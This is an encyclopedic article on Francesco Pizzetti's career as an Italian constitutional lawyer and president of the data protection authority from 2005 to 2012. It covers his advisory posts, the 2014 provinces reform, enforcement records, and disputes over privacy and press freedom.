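# Francesco Pizzetti: constitutional lawyer and president of Italy's data protection authority, 2005–2012

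## Academic posts and government service

Francesco Pizzetti, born on 21 November 1946, is an Italian constitutional lawyer who taught at the universities of Urbino and Turin. He is best known as president, from 2005 to 2012, of the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, Italy's independent data protection authority. By his own account, he had by then advised two prime ministers, run the state's school for civil servants and sat on the governing body of the administrative judges. Afterwards he took a position in the debate over the 2014 reform of Italy's provinces, and taught and wrote on digital law.

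He also signs as Franco Pizzetti and sometimes as Francesco Maria Pizzetti. A university library catalogue lists his *Sette anni di protezione dati in Italia*, a book on his board's seven years in office, under Franco Pizzetti. Two other Pizzettis are easy to confuse with him. Federico Gustavo Pizzetti, a public law professor in Milan, also took his law degree at Turin, but in 1999, according to the Centro Einaudi, a Turin research centre. Luciano Pizzetti was a senator and an undersecretary in the prime minister's office. He is the Pizzetti named in *Missioni e viaggi di servizio Autorità politiche* (2017), a list of official journeys from the Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri.

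The Garante supervises how companies and public bodies handle personal data. The Chamber of Deputies and the Senate each elect two members of its four-person board, the Collegio, and the four choose a president among themselves. During Pizzetti's presidency the Garante applied Legislative Decree 196 of 2003, known as the Privacy Code, which let the board inspect organisations, rule on complaints, impose fines, and ban or block unlawful uses of data. The board could also issue a formal order, or *provvedimento*, prescribing safeguards for one body or a whole sector. It gave opinions on draft government rules and reported to Parliament every year. Article 153 of the Code required independent members with recognised expertise in law or computing, but in practice the parties chose them. Blitz Quotidiano, an Italian news site, reported that the two largest parties took two seats each on the board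 that followed Pizzetti's, and counted only two of the four members as recognised legal experts. A constitutional lawyer was an obvious candidate for the board, given that its work concerned a fundamental right. Pizzetti described data protection this way to Parliament in *Discorso del Presidente Francesco Pizzetti* (2010), and said that the European Union's Lisbon Treaty had at last recognised the right in full.

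The main source for Pizzetti's career outside the Garante is the *CV sintetico di Francesco Maria Pizzetti*, a one-page CV dated 1 September 2019 and published by COREP, a Turin consortium for continuing education. It is his own account, since it ends with "in fede", the formula Italian signatories use to vouch for a document. It is the only source for his degree, the Urbino chair, the university offices and the government posts described below. The dates he gives are consistent with public records of the governments and institutions he worked for, but those records do not name him.

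### Urbino and Turin

Pizzetti graduated in law from Turin in 1970 with the highest mark and a commendation that his thesis deserved publication. According to his CV, he was full professor of constitutional law at Urbino from 1973 to 1980. He then held the same chair at Turin until he retired.

The Urbino date is the most surprising in the one-page CV. Pizzetti was 26 for almost all of 1973 and had graduated three years before. Full chairs in Italy were awarded by national competition, and candidates normally spent years in junior posts first. An exceptional candidate could have won a chair at that age, but the CV may also combine a junior teaching post and a later chair in a single line. Only Urbino's appointment records or the ministry's competition results could settle the question. His title of emeritus professor does not, because Italian law requires twenty years in a full chair and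 his time at Turin meets that requirement on its own.

The year he retired is unclear too. The byline of Pizzetti (2018), in *La protezione dei dati personali dalla direttiva al nuovo regolamento*, describes him as full professor at Turin, and the 2019 CV calls him emeritus. If both were current, he retired in 2018 or 2019. But bylines often lag behind an author's position, and he turned 70 in 2016, so he may have retired earlier.

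At Turin he was also pro-rector from 1984 to 1987 and vice-rector from 1987 to 1996. In both posts he was a deputy to the rector, the elected head of an Italian university. The CV does not list his duties in either post. He seems to have been vice-rector during his first period in Rome, and he left the post in 1996, the year a new prime minister hired him.

According to his CV, Pizzetti has written more than 200 books, articles and case notes on constitutional and regional law, administrative reform and data protection, and is a member of the scientific council of the journal *le Regioni*. The CV names only two books, both recent and on data protection. His work on local government is much easier to follow from 2012 onwards.

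### Advising prime ministers, training officials, governing judges

Pizzetti advised Giovanni Goria on constitutional affairs in 1987–1988 and Romano Prodi from 1996 to 1998. Such an adviser tells the prime minister whether a bill or decree is likely to survive constitutional challenge, and how to handle questions between the government, Parliament and the regions. The adviser has no power to decide, and the advice rarely becomes public. Prodi's staff worked under Law 400, which gave the prime minister's office its first proper statute four months after Goria left in April 1988. The Constitution had called for such a law forty years earlier. Before Law 400, the office was a loose collection of units, some of which answered to other ministers.

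Prodi's first government carried out the largest administrative reform of the period. Franco Bassanini, minister for the civil service from May 1996 to October 1998 (Wikipedia, *Franco Bassanini*), used Law 59 of 1997 to move powers from the ministries to regions and local authorities without amending the Constitution. Pizzetti was advising on constitutional affairs at the time. In his 2013 paper on local government, *La riforma Delrio tra superabili problemi di costituzionalità e concreti obbiettivi*, he called the reform the broadest and most successful attempt to redistribute powers among Italy's local authorities. He also sits on the scientific council of Astrid, the policy foundation that published the paper and that Bassanini chairs. These connections do not show that he helped draft the reform, and he claims no part in it in his CV.

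From 1998 to 2001, according to his CV, Pizzetti directed the Scuola Nazionale di Amministrazione, the state school that trains civil servants. It was then called the Scuola superiore della pubblica amministrazione and took its present name in 2013, according to a decree of the Scuola Nazionale dell'Amministrazione (2024). The CV dates from 2019, so its use of the newer name is no reason to doubt it. In July 1999 the government reorganised the school by a legislative decree that a later text, reproduced by the Camera dei deputati (2023), traces to Law 59. If his dates are right, Pizzetti was in charge when this Bassanini measure changed the school, but how far he shaped the change is unknown. The school was important enough for the civil service minister to put it first among the training bodies in the Senato della Repubblica's *Rapporto sulla formazione nel settore delle pubbliche amministrazioni*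 (1999).

From 2001 to 2005 Pizzetti sat on the Consiglio di Presidenza della Giustizia Amministrativa. This council handles the appointment, transfer and discipline of judges in the administrative courts, which hear disputes between citizens and public bodies. Most members are judges elected by other judges, but a law of 2000 added four outsiders, two elected by each house of Parliament from among full professors of law and lawyers with twenty years' practice. According to an account quoted by Blitz Quotidiano, the change was meant to stop the council from becoming a mere guild of the judges it governs. Pizzetti was a professor, not a judge, so he almost certainly held one of these seats, although the CV does not specify. Members serve four years, according to a Camera dei deputati report on the administrative courts, and a by-election notice on vLex, a legal database, shows that another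 member of the same council took office by a decree of 19 February 2001. A four-year term from that month ends in early 2005, which fits the dates of Pizzetti's service and the start of his presidency of the Garante that year.

### The 2014 law on provinces and metropolitan cities

Pizzetti's role in the next major reform of local government is far better documented, because he argued for it in print while Parliament was debating it.

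Provinces are the tier between Italy's municipalities and its regions. In August 2011 the European Central Bank asked Italy to abolish or merge such intermediate layers, and Mario Monti's government began cutting them back by decree-law, an emergency measure that takes effect at once but lapses unless Parliament converts it into law. In July 2013 the Constitutional Court struck the provisions down in judgment 220. The court held that decree-laws are for urgent matters, and that redesigning an entire tier of government named in the Constitution is not one. The ruling also struck down the rules for metropolitan cities, a tier for the largest urban areas. Statute had provided for this tier since 1990 and the Constitution since 2001, but no government had yet created it.

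Enrico Letta's government responded with two bills. One would have removed the provinces from the Constitution. The other was an ordinary bill, the Camera dei deputati's *Disposizioni sulle Città metropolitane, sulle Province, sulle unioni e fusioni di Comuni* (2013). It was known as the Delrio bill, after the regional affairs minister, Graziano Delrio. It set up the metropolitan cities and kept the provinces, but mayors and municipal councillors, rather than citizens, would elect the provincial councils from among themselves. Italian lawyers call bodies elected this way second-level bodies.

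The change split the profession. On 11 October 2013 forty-four constitutional and public lawyers published an appeal to Parliament against the bill. The provinces' association opposed it and the municipalities' association backed it. Pizzetti had by then written an opinion for Delrio, who filed it with the Chamber's constitutional affairs committee together with opinions from at least eighteen other jurists. In the same month Pizzetti led the working group at the constitutional lawyers' annual congress in Padua where the two camps first debated the bill. He was a committed defender of the bill and one of several advisers to Delrio, its sponsor. It is unclear whether he wrote any of its text, and his paper contains no claim that he did. His CV lists service as adviser to "several" ministers without naming them, and Delrio may well be one.

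Pizzetti began his case with judgment 220, from which he concluded that Parliament may reshape the provinces by ordinary law so long as it does not abolish them, and may abolish them by constitutional law without any limit. The first conclusion follows closely from the court's words. The second goes further than the passage he quotes, in which the court said only that abolishing a tier of government requires a constitutional law. That leaves open whether some principle of the Constitution protects the tier even against amendment, as Stelio Mangiameli, the colleague Pizzetti was answering, believed.

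Pizzetti and his critics disagreed over whether local autonomy requires provinces to be directly elected. The critics held that without direct provincial elections citizens lose a level of representation, and some thought this breached the European Charter of Local Self-Government. Pizzetti replied that mayors and councillors are elected, so a body they choose still represents their communities. He had defended indirectly elected provinces at a conference in June 2012, when the criticism was aimed at Monti's first decree, and said he was now more convinced of that view.

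His more original argument concerned Article 5 of the Constitution, which protects local autonomy. Lawyers, including Pizzetti by his own admission, had long read it as requiring every tier of government to be built alike. But the constitutional reform of 2001 added a principle of differentiation to Article 118, under which public functions may go to different bodies according to what each is suited to do. He argued that the two articles together let Parliament give provinces a different kind of council from a municipality's. The argument's weak point is that it applies Article 118, which deals with the distribution of functions, to how councils are chosen as well. A critic could accept differentiated powers and still insist on direct elections. Pizzetti also had a practical reason, which was that he thought Italy too small in territory and population to sustain the arrangement his opponents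 were defending.

Parliament passed the bill in April 2014 as Law 56. *Una grande riforma istituzionale* (Pizzetti, 2014) called it a profound break with a model of local government dating back to the national law of 1865, which extended the Kingdom of Sardinia's system to the rest of Italy. A month later, *La complessa architettura della l. n. 56* (Pizzetti, 2014) described the resulting structure, in which municipalities and regions answer directly to voters but three kinds of body above the municipalities do not.

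In 2015 the legal publisher Giuffrè brought out a commentary on the Delrio law under Pizzetti's editorship. To get the bill through the Senate quickly, the government had made it a confidence vote, which meant putting the whole text into one article of 151 paragraphs. The commentary restores the original order, with separate chapters on metropolitan cities, provinces, Rome, and unions and mergers of municipalities. Cavaggion, in *Recensione del libro “La riforma degli enti territoriali”*, judged it an unequalled guide to the law. Pizzetti called the law a "masterpiece of constitutional engineering" and expected it to follow the path of Bassanini's Law 59, whose main lines the 2001 reform had later written into the Constitution. Cavaggion was cooler about this assumption, and found that the book had left in the background the possibility that voters would reject the constitutional reform meant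 to complete the law. They did so on 4 December 2016. The vote did not undermine the legal case Pizzetti had made in 2013, since he had always maintained that the law was valid under the existing Constitution. But the provinces, which the government had slimmed down to await abolition, now had to carry on indefinitely.

A few weeks later, if the CV is right, Pizzetti returned to government with responsibility for that problem. It lists him as chief of staff in 2017 to Enrico Costa, minister for regional affairs and the family. A chief of staff (*capo di gabinetto*) runs the minister's private office and turns political decisions into instructions for the department's officials. The Dipartimento per gli affari regionali e le autonomie's *Direttiva generale per l’azione amministrativa e la gestione* (2017) records that Costa's brief included regional affairs and local autonomies. Costa left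 office on 20 July 2017, according to the Ministero dell'Interno's *Enrico Costa* (2022), a candidate's CV, so Pizzetti would have served him for less than seven months that year.

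## Supervising databases, companies and public bodies, 2005–2012

The Senate elected Pizzetti and Giuseppe Fortunato to the Garante's board on 16 March 2005. The Chamber of Deputies elected the other two members, Mauro Paissan and Giuseppe Chiaravalloti, the outgoing president of the Calabria region. The four members made Pizzetti president on 18 April. Chiaravalloti became vice-president. The votes appear in *Settimana 03.03.05* (2005), a chronicle of the month on the constitutional law website Forum costituzionale.

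The new board took over from one led by the jurist Stefano Rodotà. Paissan had also sat on Rodotà's board, according to the Quirinale's record of the Italian president's engagements (2005). Fortunato's election drew criticism within weeks. In May 2005 the Winston Smith Project, a privacy group, gave him a "Lifetime Menace" prize at Italy's first Big Brother Awards. The jury said he had a final conviction for a serious privacy offence, according to EDRi's *Big Brother Award for new member Italian DPA* (2005). He had demanded the mobile phone records of the mayor of Naples and five council members, then presented his findings to the press.

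The length of the board's term seems to have changed while the board was in office. Members now serve seven years and cannot be reappointed, according to the Parlamento italiano. That cannot have been the rule in 2005, because Paissan went straight from one board to the next. The Camera dei deputati's *Conversione in legge, con modificazioni, del decreto-legge 7 agosto 2019, n. 75* (2019) cites article 47-quater of a December 2007 decree-law among the rules on the board. By July 2009, Pizzetti expected to serve seven years, of which four had passed (*Discorso del Presidente*, 2009). Parliament most likely introduced the single seven-year term through article 47-quater and applied it to the sitting members. It elected their successors on 6 June 2012.

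### What the yearly figures measure

The table draws on Pizzetti's speeches to Parliament, given each summer on the previous calendar year, and on the summaries the Garante published in English. An appeal (*ricorso*) was a formal complaint with fixed deadlines, typically from someone who had asked an organisation for their own data and got no proper answer.

| Year | Board decisions | Appeals decided | Checks and inspections | Fines, in euros |
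|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 724 | 634 | 200 | not given |
| 2006 | 630 | 435 | 350 | not given |
| 2007 | about 500 | 316 | 452 | 814,625 |
| 2008 | 524 | not given | over 10% more than in 2007 | over 1 million |
| 2009 | almost 600 | 360 | 449 | 1,572,432 |
| 2010 | about 600 | not given | about 500 | 3.8 to 4.8 million |

The 2011 figures are missing because the speech on that year fell due in mid-2012, when Parliament was replacing the board.

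In July 2008 Pizzetti told Parliament that the fall in appeals was a sign of growing respect for the law. He added that many disputes now settled by themselves or went to the ordinary courts. This weakens his claim, because a dispute that moves to court is not evidence of compliance. Other figures in the same speech are also evidence against it. Between 2006 and 2007 the reports and complaints that the Garante answered rose from 2,717 to 3,078, the violations it charged from 158 to 228, and the cases it sent to prosecutors from 11 to 15. An increase in checks explains much of the rise in violations, but the Garante also charged more violations per 100 checks, 50 in 2007 compared with 45 in 2006. Appeals then rose again, to 360 in 2009.

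The numbers better fit a narrower explanation, that a new code of practice for credit reference agencies reduced appeals. These agencies record how people repay their loans, and their code came into force in 2005, according to the Italian Data Protection Authority's *Annual Report 2005 Summary* (2006). Appeals had already fallen by almost a third in 2006, the code's first full year. The Authority's *Annual Report for the Year 2009* states that most appeals in that and previous years concerned banks, finance companies and credit reference agencies. If the code caused the fall, Pizzetti was right about one industry but wrong to generalise from it.

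His other claim, that the Garante was turning from individual disputes to whole sectors and large databases, has better support. Excluding appeals, the board made about 90 decisions in 2005, 195 in 2006 and roughly 240 in 2009. Some of the 2006 increase may come from a single exercise, in which the Garante gave opinions on 106 sets of rules that public bodies had to adopt for sensitive data.

The number of checks is a poor measure of how hard the Garante pressed the largest organisations. Pizzetti counted only 24 of the 452 checks in 2007 as the more difficult and costly kind of inspection. In 2009 the Garante's own inspectors carried out 45 of the 449 checks, and the Guardia di Finanza, Italy's financial police, did the rest. The police visited hospitals and pharmacies, as well as 25 golf clubs and 10 ski-lift companies.

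Fines grew faster than any other figure, mainly because the law changed. Until 2008 the Garante could impose fines of between 500 and 60,000 euros. Critics accused it of timidity, and in July 2008 Pizzetti responded by pointing to the number and variety of its decisions, which did not answer a complaint about severity. He argued more convincingly that the Garante had very weak powers to fine, and he asked Parliament to strengthen them. A year later he reported a minimum fine of 1,000 euros and a maximum of 300,000 for the most important violations, rising to 1.2 million in the most serious cases.

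Diritto.it (2010) reports that several companies had unlawfully passed databases on millions of people to other firms for marketing, including by telephone. Under the new scale, each faced a fine of between 50,000 and 300,000 euros. The Garante also ordered companies to stop using the data and sent some files to prosecutors.

The published totals are not directly comparable, because some count money collected and others count fines imposed. In June 2010 Pizzetti (2010), in *Discorso del Presidente*, put the fines collected at more than three million euros over eighteen months, including more than a million from a single fine on a telephone operator over prepaid phone cards. For 2010, Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Investigatori privati, banche, cloud computing* (2011), a newsletter from February, gives about 3.8 million, while the Italian Data Protection Authority's *Annual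 Report for the Year 2010*, from June, gives 4.8 million. *Garante issued 4 million in fines* (2011), a notice from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, puts the 2010 total at 4 million. IAPP's *DPA issues annual report* (2011), a notice that relies on a news agency, gives "over €4 million" for 2010 and the first half of 2011 combined. Even the lower of the Garante's two figures for 2010 is more than double the total for 2009.

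### Telephone records, police files and tax data

The board's first large cases concerned databases that had been open to searches by outsiders, or by insiders without good reason. In *Discorso del Presidente*, in July, Pizzetti (2007) called the state of data protection a national emergency on a par with those in energy and the environment.

Telephone operators keep records of who called whom, when and from where, and they pass wiretap material to prosecutors. After sixteen inspections covering the four largest operators, the Garante ordered them to secure their exchanges with the courts, protect individual customers' call records and store the data properly. It issued the most detailed orders to Telecom Italia on 1 June 2006. According to the Garante, the company had to be able to identify anyone who consulted traffic data, including after the fact, and log every operation, even viewing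 a record. It also had to restrict each employee to the data their job required. These remedies suggest that staff had been able to search call records too widely and without leaving a reliable trace. Telecom Italia did not have everything in place on time, and in December 2006 the Garante moved the deadline to 31 March 2007.

The Garante also set maximum periods for keeping traffic data, but legislation extended them again, which Pizzetti criticised in 2009. By 2010 he counted telephone operators among the sectors where data protection was well established. That was perhaps a fair description of their security, but less so of their commercial use of data. In June 2009 the board had issued an order on customer profiling because operators were tracking customers' spending, habits and even income brackets, often without their proper knowledge. Operators now needed consent to profile identifiable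 customers, and had to apply to the Garante before profiling customers from aggregate data without consent.

The police database known as the CED, the largest in the country, had repeatedly been accessed without authorisation. After months of inspection, the Garante issued three orders requiring the police to reduce the number of people who could read or enter data, verify users' identity, including by biometric means, and install alarms for unusual activity. Pizzetti argued in 2007 that these measures would have prevented many of the intrusions, or at least limited them. A year later the police had still not put all of them into effect. Meanwhile, a new law let municipal police officers enter information directly into the CED, which worked against the order to reduce the number of users.

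The Garante met similar resistance elsewhere in the police. In 2010 Pizzetti reported that the Italian section of the Schengen system, through which European police forces share alerts, had carried out only part of what the board had required. In 2007 he had asked for the official list of police and court databases, because the Garante could not supervise databases it did not know about. In 2009 he expected a decree from the interior minister to settle the matter. In June 2010, despite promises, he still had no list of the police databases.

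The Garante had more success with the RIS in Parma, a Carabinieri forensic laboratory where inspectors found almost 20,000 biological samples at a time when Italy had no law on police DNA collections. By July 2009, according to Pizzetti, the Parma laboratory and its sister laboratories had fully complied with the Garante's instructions. Parliament passed a DNA database law that year and accepted most of the Garante's recommendations, but it did not adequately address the objections that the law allowed compulsory sampling of too many people and kept their data too long.

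Intruders had also looked up politicians and ordinary taxpayers in the tax register. The Garante set up a joint working group with the revenue agency, gave seven opinions, five of them in the first half of 2007, and then inspected both the agency and SOGEI, the company that runs its systems. The inspections confirmed that security was inadequate and that nobody properly controlled who was searching the register. The board issued orders to correct both problems, and in 2009 it inspected thirteen public bodies with access to the system. Pizzetti later treated the register as a success, though no independent audit confirms how well the new controls worked. He extended the same kind of inspection to INPS, the national social security institute.

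The order on system administrators, from November 2008, applied the same reasoning to every organisation with a computer network. Administrators can see, change or delete almost anything in the systems they run, yet Italian law did not even define their role. The board required organisations to:

- assess an administrator's skill and reliability before the appointment;
- keep a list of administrators and their functions, ready for inspection;
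- log each time an administrator enters a system;
- check that administrators' work complies with the security rules.

Pizzetti called it one of the most important orders of recent years. After many queries, the board revised the text in June 2009. The revision made clear that the log had to show when an administrator entered a system, but not what the administrator did there. Telecom Italia, by contrast, had to record every operation on its traffic data. The general order was therefore cheaper to follow but less useful for investigating a breach.

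### Courts, hospitals and sales calls

In 2010 Pizzetti told Parliament with unusual directness where the Garante had failed, starting with the courts. Inspections of the civil and labour sections of the Rome court had shown that data protection in judicial offices was "almost at year zero", even though their files cover separations, inheritances and disputes at work. The board issued a pilot order for Rome and repeatedly asked successive justice ministers and the judges' governing council for money and staff. Pizzetti blamed a chronic lack of resources more than individual negligence. The order had little effect for the same reason, since the Garante could prescribe locked archives and access controls but could not pay for them.

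It had more success with a narrower judicial problem, the large private collections of telephone and other data that technical experts could build up by working for several prosecutors at once. In 2008 the board ordered these experts to hand everything to the authority that had appointed them, keep no copies, and combine data from different inquiries only if all the judicial authorities involved agreed.

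Hospitals followed the Garante's guidelines on patients' dignity unevenly, and Pizzetti attributed this to poor organisation and even to the buildings themselves.

Parliament changed the rules on unwanted sales calls against the Garante's advice. The board had repeatedly banned companies from using numbers from telephone directories to make sales calls to people who had not agreed to them. In 2009 a law allowed companies to keep using numbers from directories compiled before August 2005. The board responded by making companies prove where their numbers came from and forbidding them to use the calls to collect consent for later marketing. A second law then replaced prior consent with an opt-out register, so companies could call anyone not on it. In January 2010 the European Commission wrote to the Italian government that the changes breached two EU directives. The letter was the first step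 towards infringement proceedings and the strongest outside support the Garante received in the dispute.

The register worked badly. In his June 2011 speech, Pizzetti said that hundreds of complaints had arrived since February, more than twice as many as in 2010 (Italian Data Protection Authority, 2011). Over 90 per cent concerned breaches of the register. Investigators also struggled to establish who was responsible, because companies hired call centres to make the calls. He promised heavy penalties, but a year earlier he had admitted that higher fines had not made the industry obey.

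### Lighter rules for companies

Pizzetti accepted that data protection law imposed needless paperwork, especially on small firms, but he wanted the Garante rather than Parliament to decide what to cut. In 2007 the Chamber voted to exempt firms with up to fifteen employees from the rules for routine administration and accounting. He objected, arguing that obligations should vary with the risk and that no whole sector should be exempt. The Garante then simplified customer notices, security requirements and the procedures for company mergers. It also began to let multinational groups send data abroad under a single set of binding internal rules.

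Pizzetti argued that a regulator could adjust technical rules quickly as technology changed, while amendments passed under pressure from business often went too far. This was also an argument for the Garante's own power, and companies had reason to prefer an exemption in law to guidance that a future board could withdraw. He made the case again in 2011, when he said most of the privacy changes in a government decree on economic development were unacceptable. He thought they would reduce people's protection and cost businesses more in litigation than they saved in paperwork. He also warned that a directly binding EU regulation would probably replace much of the national law within a few years.

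### The European working party on police and justice

The WPPJ brought together European data protection authorities to deal with police and judicial data, where common EU rules were weak. Pizzetti's chairmanship is one of the few honours in his record from other countries' regulators, although the surviving accounts of it come from him and the Garante.

The CV published by COREP dates the chairmanship from 2008, which is probably a year late. In July 2007 Pizzetti told Parliament that the group had recently been formed and had given its presidency to the Italian authority. An earlier start also fits the renewals, since the other authorities unanimously confirmed the Italian presidency for two more years in 2009 and had conferred it a third time by June 2011. The CV's date may mark when Pizzetti took the chair in person, as the 2007 speech mentions only the authority. The Garante's summary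 for 2010 names its president as chair.

Under Italian chairmanship, the WPPJ pressed the EU Council on the rules for carrying out the Prüm Treaty, which lets police forces compare DNA profiles across borders. The Italians also gave evidence to the European Parliament's civil liberties committee, on behalf of the Garante and the WPPJ, about fingerprints in passports, including children's, and the ethnic profiling of immigrants. The group could not bind governments, and in 2011 Pizzetti was still complaining that Italy's own government had not put into effect the Prüm provisions on DNA or the EU's framework decision on police data.

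## Privacy against press freedom and public transparency

Pizzetti's board drew its sharpest criticism over journalism and public records, where protecting a person's data meant withholding information from the public. Italy is unusual in giving its data protection authority specific powers over the press. The Garante acknowledged in an English text on those powers that "the accusation of censorship is forever lurking in the background".

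Italian journalists follow a code of practice that the Order of Journalists, their professional body, drew up with the Garante. They may publish details that are essential to a story of public interest, but must leave out uninvolved relatives and respect people's dignity and sex life, even when writing about public figures. When gathering information, they must say who they are and avoid tricks. The Order can discipline those who break the code, and victims can go to court. The Garante's board could also block or ban any further use of the data. Pizzetti called this power a sort of "atomic bomb" when he gave evidence to the Senate's justice committee in July 2006 (Senato della Repubblica, *Indagine conoscitiva sul fenomeno delle intercettazioni telefoniche*, 2006). He said the board had used it two or three times that year, including once after the press published a murder victim's phone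 records and so linked people to the crime merely because they had exchanged calls with the victim.

### Secret drug tests on politicians and clubbers

Three months later the board used the power against a television programme. *Le Iene*, a satirical show on a channel owned by Silvio Berlusconi's family company, announced that it had secretly tested 50 members of the Chamber of Deputies for drugs. A reporter posing as an interviewer from a satellite channel asked them about the budget while a fake make-up artist took samples by dabbing their foreheads. *Italy TV show blocked after exposing politicians' drug use*, a Reuters story in the NZ Herald, reported that twelve samples tested positive for cannabis and four for cocaine. On 10 October 2006, the day of the planned broadcast, the board blocked all use of the samples, images and results. In December it turned the block into a ban.

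The Garante's annual report, *Stato di attuazione del codice in materia di protezione dei dati personali* (2007), gives the board's reasoning. The programme committed the violation before anything aired, when it collected health data unfairly and without disclosing its purpose. The producers' plan not to reveal individual results therefore made no difference.

Several of the tested deputies wanted the programme shown. Alessandra Mussolini, a right-wing member of the European Parliament, called "the censoring of a journalistic inquiry" a disgrace. Alfonso Pecoraro Scanio, the environment minister, came closer to the public-interest argument for broadcasting it, complaining of absurd laws that punished young people for smoking a joint while people in high office took cocaine.

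In July 2007 Pizzetti answered the charge that the board had given politicians special protection. He said it had acted "even though" they were politicians, because nobody may obtain medical data by deceit. He added that biological samples can reveal a person's health and life expectancy, and that cheap tests could encourage people to test one another secretly.

His best evidence was a second order, issued on 19 October, which blocked another *Le Iene* report based on secret drug tests in the toilets of a nightclub, although the programme had obscured the clubbers' faces. The legal reasoning was the same, but the nightclub report had already aired on 10 October, the evening the politicians' report was due. The clubbers therefore got their order nine days after the broadcast, while the deputies got theirs beforehand. The producers had announced the politicians' tests in advance, which may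 explain the difference. Pizzetti's answer also left open whether a strong enough public interest could ever justify deception. The public lost little in practice, however, because newspapers had already put the overall results on their front pages.

Italy's highest court, the Court of Cassation, later took a similar view of the reporters' conduct. In June 2008 it rejected an appeal by two members of the programme fined for invasion of privacy, according to Italy Magazine's *MP drug expose' TV prank rapped* (2008). The court called their behaviour "deceitful and fraudulent" and dismissed the argument that the programme would have masked the deputies' faces and voices. The case concerned the reporters' liability, so it did not settle whether the Garante had been entitled to stop a broadcast.

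### Wiretaps and sexual details

Italian prosecutors must give the parties access to the wiretaps they intend to use. Newspapers may then report the contents, even where they may not reproduce the document itself. From the summer of 2005, they reported wiretapped conversations at length, first about bank takeovers and later about football. Many of the conversations mentioned people who were not suspected of anything.

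On 21 June 2006 the board issued a general order reminding journalists of their code. The board told them to consider whether each detail was essential, and to take particular care with victims, third parties and sexual matters. It also asked the judges' governing council to help improve the safeguards in criminal procedure. Pizzetti told the senators that the order essentially restated existing duties. He thought using a wiretap as evidence was separate from using it as news, and that a prosecutor's need for it did not in itself give a newspaper a reason to print it.

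Press representatives gave evidence to the same committee six days after Pizzetti. Paolo Serventi Longhi, head of the journalists' union FNSI, asked Parliament to pursue the officials who leaked transcripts instead of the reporters who received them. Lorenzo Del Boca, for the Order, argued that the public also had a right to know about non-criminal conduct, such as how the state broadcaster Rai chose its staff. Both points were reasonable, but neither helped bystanders whose private conversations had already been published. Franco Siddi, also of the union, conceded that the Order's disciplinary procedure was so slow that its penalties often lost their effect.

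In March 2007 the board went further and banned the media from publishing private facts and conduct, particularly sexual ones, that were not of public interest. Journalists who disobeyed risked up to two years in prison, according to The Irish Times' *Paparazzi scam leads to tougher laws in Italy*. Prosecutors were investigating a photographic agency suspected of blackmailing celebrities and politicians with compromising pictures, and the press had drawn Silvio Sircana, spokesman for Romano Prodi's government, into the story. Pizzetti had advised Prodi a decade earlier, so the order was open to the same suspicion as the drug test ban. But the whole board had adopted it, and Pizzetti said both orders also protected people unknown to the public.

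Serventi Longhi protested that the rules were "too general" to apply, according to Italy Magazine's *Journalists protest at privacy clampdown*. The objection has some force, because a reporter facing prison needs to know in advance what counts as public interest. The jurist Giovanna De Minico (2007), in the newspaper article *Al Garante della privacy poteri troppo estesi* ("Overly broad powers for the privacy Garante"), questioned whether the board could lawfully forbid anyone from using Sircana's sexual data in future. She also asked whether its power to block and ban was compatible with Article 21 of the Constitution, which forbids subjecting the press to authorisation or censorship. A ban on future publication by an administrative body rather than a judge comes close to what that article forbids. The board could reply that Parliament had given it the power and that it was restricting only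 information the public had no interest in knowing. It is unclear whether any court ruled on the two orders.

Pizzetti told the senators in 2006 that criminal penalties for the press would cause him "extreme concern". He preferred flexible fines, but thought it would be hard to decide who should pay. He said that fining publishers might discourage them from printing private material to raise sales, but could also lead them to interfere with their editors, and that journalists did not control the editorial line. Boris Biancheri, speaking for the newspaper publishers, replied that a publisher liable for every article would need dozens of lawyers to check the paper.

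By July 2007 Pizzetti was instead proposing that the Garante award compensation if both sides accepted its decision, and that it be able to order a newspaper to publish the ruling as prominently as the original story. The order to publish was the stronger remedy, because a newspaper could avoid compensation by rejecting the decision. Publishing a ruling cannot make a secret private again, but it happens after the story has appeared, so it largely avoids the objection about censorship. In July 2008 Pizzetti welcomed a new government bill on wiretaps because it gave the Garante the power to order such publication. A year later he again appealed to Parliament not to impose criminal penalties on journalists who published information from court cases, Blitz Quotidiano reported.

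### The 2010 wiretap bill

The bill he had welcomed also restricted the publication of wiretaps, with criminal penalties for the press and sanctions for publishers. By 2010 the Alfano bill, named after the justice minister, Angelino Alfano, had become the subject of a national dispute. Pizzetti had avoided commenting, saying that Parliament could call him to give evidence whenever it wished. He finally commented in his annual report speech on 30 June, the day before a protest organised by the journalists' union.

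Pizzetti held that neither press freedom nor privacy automatically prevails, and that the balance depends on the public interest in the particular facts. Two of the board's decisions on photographs of well-known people's children illustrate this approach. It upheld a father's complaint about pictures of his children at a swimming pool, because in the circumstances publication could seriously harm them psychologically. It rejected another father's complaint about a picture of his daughter, which had been taken at a public event with his full knowledge and was plainly meant for publication.

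He then distinguished investigation from publication. In his view, a court's need to establish the facts outweighs privacy, provided judges protect what they learn, and fundamental rights set no absolute limit on the investigative methods Parliament may allow. He thought Parliament may also restrict the publication of court documents to prevent leaks from damaging an inquiry. Up to this point, he did not disagree with the bill's supporters.

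Pizzetti objected that the bill treated information differently depending on how investigators had obtained it. Newspapers could summarise other material in court documents, but not wiretaps. The sponsors justified this on privacy grounds, but the rule applied to every intercepted conversation, whatever its content, so it gave privacy complete priority in advance, without weighing individual cases. Pizzetti thought this could justify fears for press freedom, although he found the protests somewhat exaggerated because the restriction covered only wiretaps.

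He also objected that sanctions on publishers would give them a reason to intervene in what their papers printed. Italy's press law of 1948 had deliberately kept the publisher's role separate from the editor's, and he noted that few Italian publishers were only in publishing. His other objection was that the bill would create two systems, with criminal penalties for wiretaps and case-by-case decisions by the Garante and the courts for everything else. He preferred to leave all cases to them, and suggested that the Garante might consult representatives of journalists and publishers before deciding.

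Pizzetti was almost as critical of the press. Newspapers had filled whole pages with wiretaps about politics, sport and show business but almost never about organised crime, so he suspected that sales mattered more to them than the public interest. He also rejected the claim that journalists must publish everything they learn. The name of a rape victim is news, he said, but that does not always make it publishable. He thought that requiring journalists to publish everything was the same mistake as banning them from publishing any wiretap, because either rule would apply regardless of the facts of the case.

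The argument is consistent, but two parts of his record weaken it. In 2008 he had described wiretaps as among the most invasive intrusions into private life, since they override the constitutional freedom of communication. That is a reason to treat them differently from other evidence, and the bill's supporters could have quoted him. The March 2007 order is also hard to reconcile with his objection to restrictions imposed in advance. Unlike the bill, the order contained a public-interest test, but the part that De Minico criticised applied to anyone who might publish the material in future.

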